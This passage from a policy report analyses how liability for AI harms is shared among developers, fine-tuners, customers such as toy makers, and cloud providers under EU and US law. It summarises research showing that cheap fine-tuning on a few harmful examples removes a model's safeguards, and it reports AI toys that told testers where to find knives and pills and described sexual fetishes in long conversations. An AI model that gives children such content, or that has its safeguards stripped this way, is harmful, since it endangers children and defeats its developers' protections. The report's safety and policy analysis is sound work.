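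It may also be unclear who did the fine-tuning. Customers often send their data to the developer, which trains the model on its own machines and never releases the fine-tuned version. The Commission decides such cases individually, and considers who controls the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer controls them, it may count as the firm that modified the model.

### When a little training changes a lot

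The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Training it on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. The recruitment firm's old applications are harmless data of that kind, so the firm could unknowingly weaken the model's safeguards by training on them, using only 0.02% of the original computation.

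Other researchers have proposed tests that would catch this. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type. System prompts and minor fine-tuning would count as insubstantial. Heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and deliberately breaking a model's safeguards would count as substantial, however little computation they took. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the model's abilities or answers before and after modification.

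The Commission's reply is mainly about small firms. Many European businesses modify models instead of developing their own, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson as saying that a firm making a small modification should not be "unduly burdened". The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the threshold is high and that most fine-tuners will stay below it. A firm can also calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts, whereas under a behavioural test it would learn which law applied only after it had paid for the training. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and leave open a change of approach.

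Becoming a model provider would do little for safety in most cases, because Article 53 is about documentation and copyright. Under it, the recruitment firm would have to describe its 500,000 applications, but would not have to test whether the model's safeguards had survived fine-tuning. The firm already has to test its hiring tool because the tool is high-risk, however little training the firm did.

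This reply fails in two situations. The first is when a product is outside the high-risk list, as many companion chatbots are. A start-up could remove a model's safeguards with a few dollars' worth of training and have neither a model provider's duties nor those of a high-risk system's provider. The second is when a model has systemic risk, because its provider must assess and reduce that risk as well as document the model. The Commission makes large-scale fine-tuners of such models share this duty because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of so much added training. This implies that the developer is supposed to foresee the effects of smaller changes. It has some chance of doing so when customers fine-tune the model on its machines, but much less when they download it.

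A compromise would be to keep the computing threshold for documentation and add a short safety test for anyone who releases a fine-tuned version of a powerful model. The test would only need to check whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before fine-tuning, which takes much less work than measuring everything it can do.

### What applies now and what has been postponed

Most of the duties in the hiring example are not yet in force. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2027.

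| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | Recruitment firm, supermarket | February 2025; relaxed in July 2026 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | Model developer | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Designing chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI | Recruitment firm, if its tool talks to applicants | August 2026 |
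| High-risk duties for hiring tools (Articles 16, 25 and 26) | All three firms | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Makers and users of those products | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. National authorities gained their powers on the same day, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up an authority.

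The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without standards, the recruitment firm would have had to guess how accurate a hiring tool must be. That makes the delay defensible, but it leaves applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

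Some applicants will wait longer for protection, because if the recruitment firm sells even one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to that design until somebody changes it significantly. The exemption also covers private employers such as the supermarket. It gives the firm a reason to launch early and then leave the tool unchanged, but the firm may not be able to do so, since the developer can update or withdraw the underlying model. Courts may well have to decide whether a new version of a rented model counts as a significant change in the tool's design.

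### The revised Product Liability Directive

Breaching the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act does not give an injured person a right to damages. The EU provides that right partly through the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Like American strict product liability, the directive does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless.

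The old directive dates from 1985 and does not mention software. The new one expressly makes software a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. This settles the question Judge Conway had to decide about Character.AI, which was whether the software counted as a product. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

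The directive would rarely help a rejected job applicant, however. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Discrimination and lost earnings are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so a European applicant with a complaint like Derek Mobley's against Workday would have to rely on national discrimination law. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so it would not have helped the organisations whose systems AI models broke into in 2026.

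To see how the directive divides liability, suppose the hiring tool also writes to unsuccessful applicants. Because of a flaw in the model, the tool sends one applicant pages of abuse, and she develops depression, which a doctor diagnoses. A court values her loss at €60,000.

She can sue the recruitment firm as manufacturer of the tool and the model developer as manufacturer of a defective component. Against the developer, she has to show only that the model was defective and made the tool defective, not that the developer took part in designing the tool. The two firms are jointly and severally liable, so if the recruitment firm has gone bankrupt, the developer pays the full €60,000. In Florida, the developer would usually have owed only its own share.

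The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the tool's design or in the recruitment firm's instructions, for example if the firm had told the model to be brutally frank. It may also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. It generally cannot argue that the model was sound when first sold if an update it controlled introduced the flaw.

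Claims should also be easier to prove. A court can order a firm to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the firm refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's high-risk requirements might be such rules, but for hiring tools they start to apply almost a year after the directive does.

No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, so a clause in the tool's terms of use capping damages at €100 would not affect her claim. The firms can still indemnify each other, as BP and Transocean did. Under a special rule in the directive, customers of small software suppliers can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from them for damages paid. The rule protects a small supplier from a large customer, the reverse of the recruitment firm's position.

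### Is a fine-tuner a manufacturer?

The recruitment firm is liable as a manufacturer because it made the hiring tool. A firm that only fine-tunes a model and passes it on could also be liable. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment.

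The amount of computation used in fine-tuning does not affect whether a firm is a manufacturer under the directive. A firm that removed a model's safeguards with ten examples would probably be one, even though it was far below the one-third threshold and so not a provider under the Commission's guidelines. A single test would let a firm find out once whether a model has become its own, but the two tests serve different purposes. The guidelines determine who must write documents for every model, so a simple and predictable rule is worth some inaccuracy. A court hearing a damages claim can examine what the fine-tuning did, because it is considering only one model, which has already hurt somebody.

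A fine-tuner is not liable if it proves that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect. Someone who fits a new exhaust to a car can easily prove that this did not affect the brakes. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so a fine-tuner would struggle to prove that any behaviour was untouched. It could compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original's, but only if it had kept a copy of the original or the developer still offered it. A careful fine-tuner would therefore test both versions before release and keep the results.

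The original developer may also remain liable. A modification is still within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it, and a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has arguably consented to the modifications its customers make. The same argument might apply to a developer that publishes its weights under a commercial licence allowing any modification.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

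In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability leaves out. It would have changed how claimants prove fault-based claims under national law. The Commission gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example of a case where the directive would make compensation easier to obtain.

A rejected applicant often cannot show why the tool scored her as it did. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the recruitment firm or the supermarket to disclose evidence about the tool. If she then showed that the firm had neglected its duty to check the training data, the court could have presumed that this neglect caused her low score, unless the firm proved otherwise. She would still have had to show that she lost the job because of the score and that national law allows compensation for such a loss.

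In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's lawmakers, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that a third law would add cost and confusion. Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a mistake that would leave companies and victims with different rules in each country. In spring 2025, consumer and civil-society groups urged the Commission to start work on new liability rules.

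The industry argument is weak for hiring tools, because the product liability rules don't cover discrimination and the AI Act doesn't provide compensation. Under EU discrimination law, an applicant who presents facts suggesting discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. But that claim is normally against the employer, here the supermarket, and would rarely reach the recruitment firm that failed to check its data or the developer whose model was biased from the start.

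Some critics of the withdrawal did not want the old proposal back. In a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee in July 2025, the law professor Andrea Bertolini argued that rules about proving fault would have achieved little, because each country would still have applied its own idea of fault. Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim. The victim could then claim without finding out which firm had made the mistake, and the firms would have to settle that among themselves.

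## A talking toy: what AI contracts assign to model developers and customers

The firms in an AI deployment chain agree in advance on much of how they will share a loss, whatever the law gives victims. They do this in the contract under which a developer sells access to its model, which also contains the developer's safety rules for its customers. The case of a teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore toy company, shows how well such rules work.

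### What the testers heard

Kumma is a toy bear that costs $99 and has a microphone and speaker inside. A commercial language model generates its replies over the internet. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. They could test only three of the four because the other could not hold an internet connection.

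Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could use a website to switch it to another model. With GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. With a model from the French developer Mistral, it explained in four steps how to light a match.

In short exchanges, all three toys tended to steer away from sex and drugs, though Kumma often gave some information first. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, described sexual fetishes in detail and brought up new ones itself. The researchers had introduced the subject, and they concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. But a child could easily ask where the knives are.

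The other two toys did better. Curio's stuffed rocket usually changed the subject, and the Miko 3 robot usually referred the child to a grown-up. Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, the toy makers' own safeguards probably explain much of the difference. Miko 3 also remembered a few prompts at most, so its conversations had little chance to drift. But Murray and colleagues could not establish which models these two toys used, so the comparison is only suggestive.

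OpenAI had some warning of the problem. A child may well talk to a favourite toy for an hour, and in August 2025, three months before the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

### Who had to test the bear

US law requires an independent laboratory to test any product designed mainly for children 12 or under. Murray and colleagues say there are more than 100 tests and safety standards for toys. The hazards they describe, such as lead, sharp edges, small parts and accessible batteries, are physical or chemical. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma, but it would have had trouble arguing that a talking teddy bear was meant mainly for adults. As the toy's maker, it was therefore responsible for getting the bear tested, though it is much less clear that anyone had to test what the bear said.

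FoloToy told two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, that it worked with TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) sent in February, the senators asked whether TÜV Rheinland had ever tested an AI product, which tests it had run, and why FoloToy's safeguards had failed. A parallel U.S. Senate letter asked Curio about a 2024 audit of one of its toys by kidSAFE, a certification scheme. In January, the Senate Commerce Committee had written to ask the federal product safety regulator what independent testing, "if any", AI toys go through before sale.

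Even a good test would soon be out of date. A laboratory that has measured the lead in a bear's paint need not measure it again next month, but Kumma gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and its owner could replace the model in a minute. A laboratory that passed the bear when it ran on GPT-4o would have learned little about how it behaved on Mistral's model.

OpenAI's usage policies left child safety to the customer. They required businesses to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content, but Murray and colleagues could not find out whether a business had to use the detection tools that OpenAI offered. OpenAI told Murray's team that it permitted no users under 13, yet it allowed toy companies to build on its models.

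### The suspension and the return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and promised to audit all of them for safety. After a week-long audit, Kumma went back on sale at the same price of $99, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

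It is hard to tell what the bear has run on since.

| When | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG's 2025 tests | GPT-4o by default; Mistral's model as an option | The researchers' own use of the toy |
| After the suspension | A chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance | FoloToy's website, according to the news agency AFP |
| After sales restarted | GPT-5.1 among the options | FoloToy's customer portal |
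| Early 2026 | GPT-5.1, according to FoloToy; no OpenAI access, according to OpenAI | PIRG's follow-up report |

The portal led the technology site Futurism to report, in Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, that OpenAI had relented. Neither company had confirmed this, and OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy was still cut off. The article also attributed the advice about knives and pills to Mistral's model, but Murray and colleagues had recorded it on GPT-4o. When one toy uses several models, even a reporter following the story closely can blame the wrong supplier.

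FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, or opened a new account under another name. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, raises both possibilities and notes that OpenAI would not clarify the matter. An accident investigator would need to know which was true before deciding whether OpenAI was involved.

The suspension did have some effect. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025, the bear no longer explained fetishes or how to light a match. But FoloToy had lost its main supplier, attracted bad publicity and come under pressure from senators, all within a few weeks, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to OpenAI.

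### Usage policies as a safety rule

Unlike most suppliers of parts, a model developer can cut off products that customers have already sold. If OpenAI stops answering a toy maker's requests, every bear that depends on its model is affected that day. But the toy maker can send the requests to another developer, and Kumma already had alternatives available. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot cut anyone off, because the customer has its own copy.

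Cutting off a customer also depends on finding the violation. OpenAI said of its rules on minors that "we monitor and enforce them", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. It later said that it runs classifiers, programs that label text automatically, to help protect minors. But a consumer group's warning about a $99 bear prompted the suspension.

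The bear's conversations may have been hard for a classifier to catch, because the rules allow a chatbot to discuss fetishes with an adult but not with a child. To apply the rules, the developer has to know what its customer is selling. It might infer this from the customer's standing instructions, if they mention a teddy bear or a young listener, but it could simply ask when the customer signs up.

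For its follow-up, PIRG applied for developer access at five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore, and only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built an imitation teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. R.J. Cross, who worked on both reports, said AI companies should at least keep a list of customers who say they are making something for children.

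A stricter written rule does not help much without such checks. Google forbids businesses to use its models in products for minors, while OpenAI allows it under certain conditions. Yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers said the toys used Google's Gemini. Some sellers may have been lying, but Google would need to investigate to find out.

A usage policy, then, resembles the safety requirements a US offshore operator sets for its contractors, but the developer supervises its customers less closely. An operator has its own staff on the rig, while a developer often knows only the customer's account and loses revenue whenever it enforces the policy. "Keep minors safe" is also a required result, with no steps for achieving it. A more useful clause would require the toy maker to test hour-long conversations before launch, repeat the test after each change of model, and send the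 developer the results.

### What the standard terms cover

The usage policy is one part of the contract, and other clauses determine which firm pays. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, followed much the same pattern. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

Under these terms, the developer promises little about what a model will say. It provides the service largely "as is", and the customer must judge whether the answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. If the model gave an unsuitable answer, a toy maker would therefore struggle to show that the developer had broken the contract.

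If the customer did show a breach, a cap would limit its damages, usually to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't depend on how much harm the product can do. A toy that has short, cheap conversations generates small fees and therefore has a low cap, even if many children use it.

The developers' standard indemnities cover claims about intellectual property, mostly copyright. If a novelist sues the toy maker because the bear recites her book, the developer may have to defend the case and pay the damages. None of these indemnities covers a child's burns or damage to a neighbour's house. Microsoft made its promise about a model's output conditional on the customer keeping the required safety filters switched on.

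The developer is the better firm to bear the risk of copyright claims because it chose the training data, which the customer cannot inspect. The customer chose to put the model in a teddy bear, which is a reason for it to bear the risk of physical harm. But the reasoning about copyright would also make the developer responsible for some physical harm, because it trained the model's safeguards and the customer cannot inspect those either.

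Customers gave developers wider indemnities than they received. OpenAI's customers promised to cover outsiders' claims over the applications they built, and Microsoft's customers promised to cover claims that their use of a product had harmed somebody. The cap on liability generally did not apply to indemnities, so a customer could owe far more than it had paid in fees.

### A $10 million fire

Suppose a toy maker pays a model developer $200,000 a year. Their contract caps each firm's liability at one year's fees, except under the indemnities. A child follows a talking toy bear's instructions for lighting a match, and the fire spreads next door. The neighbours suffer $10 million in injuries and damage, and win in court against whichever firm they sue. The table shows who ends up covering the loss if both firms can pay.

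| Firm the neighbours sue | What happens under the contract | Toy maker bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | The developer's indemnity covers only intellectual property | $10 million | Nothing |
| Toy maker | It proves that the developer broke the contract, and recovers up to the cap | $9.8 million | $200,000 |
| Developer | The toy maker's indemnity repays the developer in full | $10 million | Nothing |
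| Developer | The same, but the firms have negotiated a cap on the indemnity | $200,000 | $9.8 million |

Under the standard terms, the developer bears at most 2% of the loss. The neighbours did not sign the contract, so neither the cap nor the indemnities limit what they can claim from either firm. They can sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product. In the US, however, they may have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer helped to design the bear, as Garcia would have had to do against Google. In the EU, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

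Suppose that the toy maker has only $1 million. If the neighbours can sue only the toy maker, $9 million of their loss goes uncompensated. If they win the full amount from the developer, the developer pays them $10 million, gets $1 million back under the indemnity and bears the other $9 million. The developer's wide indemnity is worth least when a small customer causes a large loss. That gives the developer a financial reason to find out who its customers are and whether they have insurance, at least if it expects courts to hold it liable.

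### The difference from knock-for-knock

A knock-for-knock scheme would do little here. It works offshore because each firm has its own people and equipment on the rig and can insure them. The developer and the toy maker have no staff in the child's house, so almost all the harm falls on outsiders. That makes the customer's indemnity more like BP's promise to pay for oil that escaped from the well.

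BP was in a much better position than a toy maker to make such a promise, because it directed the work and was far larger than Transocean. A toy maker may be tiny compared with its model's developer, and it neither designs the model nor controls its updates. Barbier enforced BP's indemnity partly because the two companies had roughly equal bargaining power. A start-up that clicked to accept standard terms could fairly say that it had no bargaining power.

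The toy maker does control some things that the developer doesn't, including the bear's instructions, how long it remembers a conversation, and whether anyone tests it with children in mind. That is a good reason to make the toy maker pay when it neglects them. The reason is weaker when the model's safeguards fail in a way that no reasonable test by the toy maker would have found. A fairer contract would have the developer cover at least part of the claims from such failures, up to a limit high enough to matter.

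### Insurance

The toy maker's promise would be worth more if an insurer backed it, but ordinary business insurance may no longer cover the fire. Many small firms rely on general liability policies when a customer or passer-by is hurt. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One of them removes cover under these policies for injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

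In the example, suppose the toy maker with $1 million in assets also has a $10 million liability policy. The insurer could pay the neighbours in full unless the policy contains the exclusion, in which case they could collect only the toy maker's $1 million and whatever they win from the developer.

Insurers have some reason for caution, because they can learn little from a toy company's past claims about how a new model will behave, and one fault in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Some insurers have begun to sell separate policies for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI product performs badly. Such an insurer may want to assess a toy before covering it, which could give the toy maker a reason to test it even though its contract with the developer gave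 none.

### The toys of 2026

A year after the first tests, PIRG tried seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and said where a child could look for hazardous objects. The $120 panda listed ten places to look for knives. The toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, the weakness that OpenAI had described in August 2025. Suspending FoloToy had dealt with only one customer, and other companies were still selling toys with the same fault.

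Shops and lawmakers have since taken action that the contracts did not bring about. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the tested toys, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (toynews-online.biz, 2026). In November, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a five-year ban on selling AI chatbot toys (Dent, *New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids*, 2026). The law also forbids making and distributing toys with built-in, internet-connected chatbots, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, 2026).

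The ban applies whichever model is inside the toy, so a company cannot escape it by changing supplier, as it could if one developer suspended it. The ban also removes the more carefully made toys along with the worst ones, and their makers cannot win an exemption by proving that their toys are safe, as a safety case would allow. The law takes effect only after the holiday shopping season.

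## Compute providers: what the owners of the data centres must do

A customer that loses access to one developer's model can often switch to another, but any large model needs powerful computers, which most customers rent. A compute provider can therefore stop some AI products when nobody else can, yet few laws require it to. The main US rule on the subject, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns where a data centre's customers are based rather than what their models do.

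### Three roles for one cloud company

A large cloud company may rent out chips, host models that other firms have trained, and resell a model under its own terms. The recruitment firm from the hiring example could rent bare machines and install a model it had downloaded. It could also choose a model from the cloud company's catalogue, accept the developer's terms and let the cloud company run the model. Or it could buy the model under the cloud company's own contract, as Microsoft's customers do with OpenAI's models.

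| Role | What the cloud company can usually see | What it can stop | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Who pays, how many chips are in use and for how long | All the customer's machines | The model, its training data and its answers |
| Hosting another firm's model | Also which model the customer uses, and how much | One model, or one customer's access to it | How the developer trained the model; often the customer's text |
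| Reselling a model under its own terms | Often the requests and answers too, through automatic filters | A single answer | How the developer trained the model; what the customer does with the answers |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a provider could learn without reading its customers' data. Billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computation it had used. But the provider could not check which data went into the training, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. In the hiring example, it might notice that the recruitment firm had spent a weekend fine-tuning a model, but not that most of the successful applicants in the firm's data were young.

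Customers have good reasons to want this secrecy. Their data may include job applications or medical records, and the cloud company may be a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a policy paper with a draft bill for Congress, proposes to ban cloud companies from using private data to copy their customers' products and from owning businesses that sell AI models.

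Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove facts about its work, such as that it ran a safety test, without revealing the data, but they think this needs more research.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes guarding the buildings and maintaining the machines. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes deciding who can log in and whether its rented machines can reach the internet. If the customer buys a more complete service, Amazon takes over more of the work.

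Microsoft has extended the idea to AI by dividing a product into three layers: the platform, the application and its use. In the hiring example, the platform is the model and the machines it runs on, the application is the recruitment firm's software, and the use is how the supermarket's managers treat the scores. A customer that rents bare machines and brings its own model is responsible for nearly everything above the hardware. A customer that buys a finished AI assistant from Microsoft leaves most of the platform and application to Microsoft, but still has to train its staff and control their access.

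This division of responsibility is useful because it assigns specific tasks in advance, which Anthropic and Irregular failed to do with their internet connection. But it covers only the cloud company and its customer. If a test like Irregular's ran on rented machines, closing the connection would be the customer's job, but the division would not specify whether the customer was the laboratory or its contractor. Cloud companies also wrote these divisions themselves, mainly to protect data and systems from attackers. The divisions offer little guidance on who must protect a job applicant from a biased score.

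### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

Banks have to check who their customers are, partly to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made US firms that rent out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers.

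Those firms would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, and that the government could infer that awareness if a company had deliberately avoided learning the facts.

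The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. It argued that a company would have to check all its customers, Americans included, to find out which are foreign. The definition of infrastructure was so vague that it might have covered blog-hosting sites. The department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500. It also quoted a presidential advisory committee that thought identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers.

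The cost comparison is weak, because a bank's review of a client can involve much more than confirming an identity. The objection about breadth is stronger, but providers could meet it by checking only customers who rent enough computing power to train a very large model. These customers would also find it harder than an ordinary hacker to use a false name, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of money.

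The proposal combined requirements from two presidential orders. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training came from President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on returning to office. *How to Regulate the Cloud* noted in September 2025 that the new administration had suggested it supported the identity checks, and urged Congress to have the rule completed without the AI reports. The agency has apparently neither completed nor formally withdrawn the rule.

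### California's shutdown clause

California's legislature passed a stronger version in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The duties would have begun when a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Running at full speed, the smallest cluster covered would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

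The cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the computing power the customer was using to train or run models, but the bill did not specify when the operator should do so. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

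The threshold would have kept the number of checks small, but it would also have left out many capable models. The original model in the EU example took about one-sixteenth as much computation to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, has no shutdown clause for data centres.

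### The November 2026 rule

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that they might rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60% in 2026.

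Export law did not clearly prevent this. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips instead. Anyone sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

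Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Norwegian data centre that rented 500 H100s to Chinese companies would be below the threshold, but if it shared work with a linked data centre that rented them another 500, the two together would be above it.

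If the data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive and passes the threshold, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. They must also investigate who owns their customers, as chip exporters must.

None of this requires a data centre to check whether a model is safe. A Norwegian company could train a dangerous model on 10,000 chips without triggering the rule's limit on remote access, while a data centre might need a licence before letting a Chinese company train a harmless translation model. The rule exempts one harmless use, commercial systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires data centres to find out who is behind an account, which a safety rule would have to require too.

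### What Congress and the EU might add

The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency clear authority over remote access, wherever the chips are. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins.

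The bill's reach depends on which cloud services it covers. The Senate version applies only to rented infrastructure. IAPS points out that a customer could avoid it by training on a managed service, where the cloud company runs more of the software, and recommends covering those services too. The House version also appears to cover finished software, so it might let the government restrict foreign access to AI models as well as chips. Both versions would regulate foreign access without imposing a general duty to prevent accidents.

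The EU's AI Act gives compute providers no role of their own. Under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, cloud and data-centre companies must manage risks to their systems and report significant incidents. That covers hackers breaking into a data centre, but not harm caused by a model running in a secure one. A cloud company can still have duties under the AI Act because of other things it sells, such as a hiring tool that carries its name.

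### Should data centres be a checkpoint?

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should protect models from theft, keep records of heavy computing use, verify what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments by checking passengers' identities and refusing to let some board. Computing is among the more concentrated parts of the AI supply chain, so a regulator would have relatively few firms to supervise and could compare their records with developers' own reports.

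A compute provider's ability to shut a model down matters most when the developer cannot or will not do so, for example because somebody has stolen the weights. When the developer cooperates, the government may not need the compute provider's help. IAPS describes how the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic then shut off access itself.

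The main objection is that compute providers know very little about the systems they would be shutting down. A rule based on the amount of computation would also miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards but takes little computation. If the recruitment firm's hiring tool turned out to be biased, a provider might have to cut off the firm's rented machines, and with them all its other services, to stop the tool, whereas the recruitment firm could withdraw the tool alone.

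Another weakness is that compute providers are not always independent of the developers they supply. Several leading developers own data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own machines, but records a company keeps on itself are a much weaker check than records kept by an outside supplier.

Customers might also leave US providers, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned they would if identity checks were required. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem, because its restrictions also apply to American-controlled chips abroad. A safety rule could do the same, but it would work only while customers had no good alternative to those chips, and other governments might resent it.

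The proposals in *How to Regulate the Cloud* could also conflict. The paper proposes both identity checks and a ban on discriminating between similar customers who use a service lawfully and reasonably. A cloud company that cut someone off on suspicion might then have to defend the decision. A law could reduce the conflict by listing the grounds for refusing service.

### Rig owner or equipment maker?

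The compute provider's position is somewhere between those of Transocean, which supplied the Deepwater Horizon and its crew, and Cameron, which supplied only the blowout preventer.

| | Transocean | Cameron | Cloud company renting chips | Cloud company reselling a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the equipment? | Its own crew | Transocean's crew | Its staff run the machines, and the customer runs the software | Its staff run both |
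| Did it watch the work? | Yes | No | It watches the machines, but not the model's behaviour | Often, with automatic filters |
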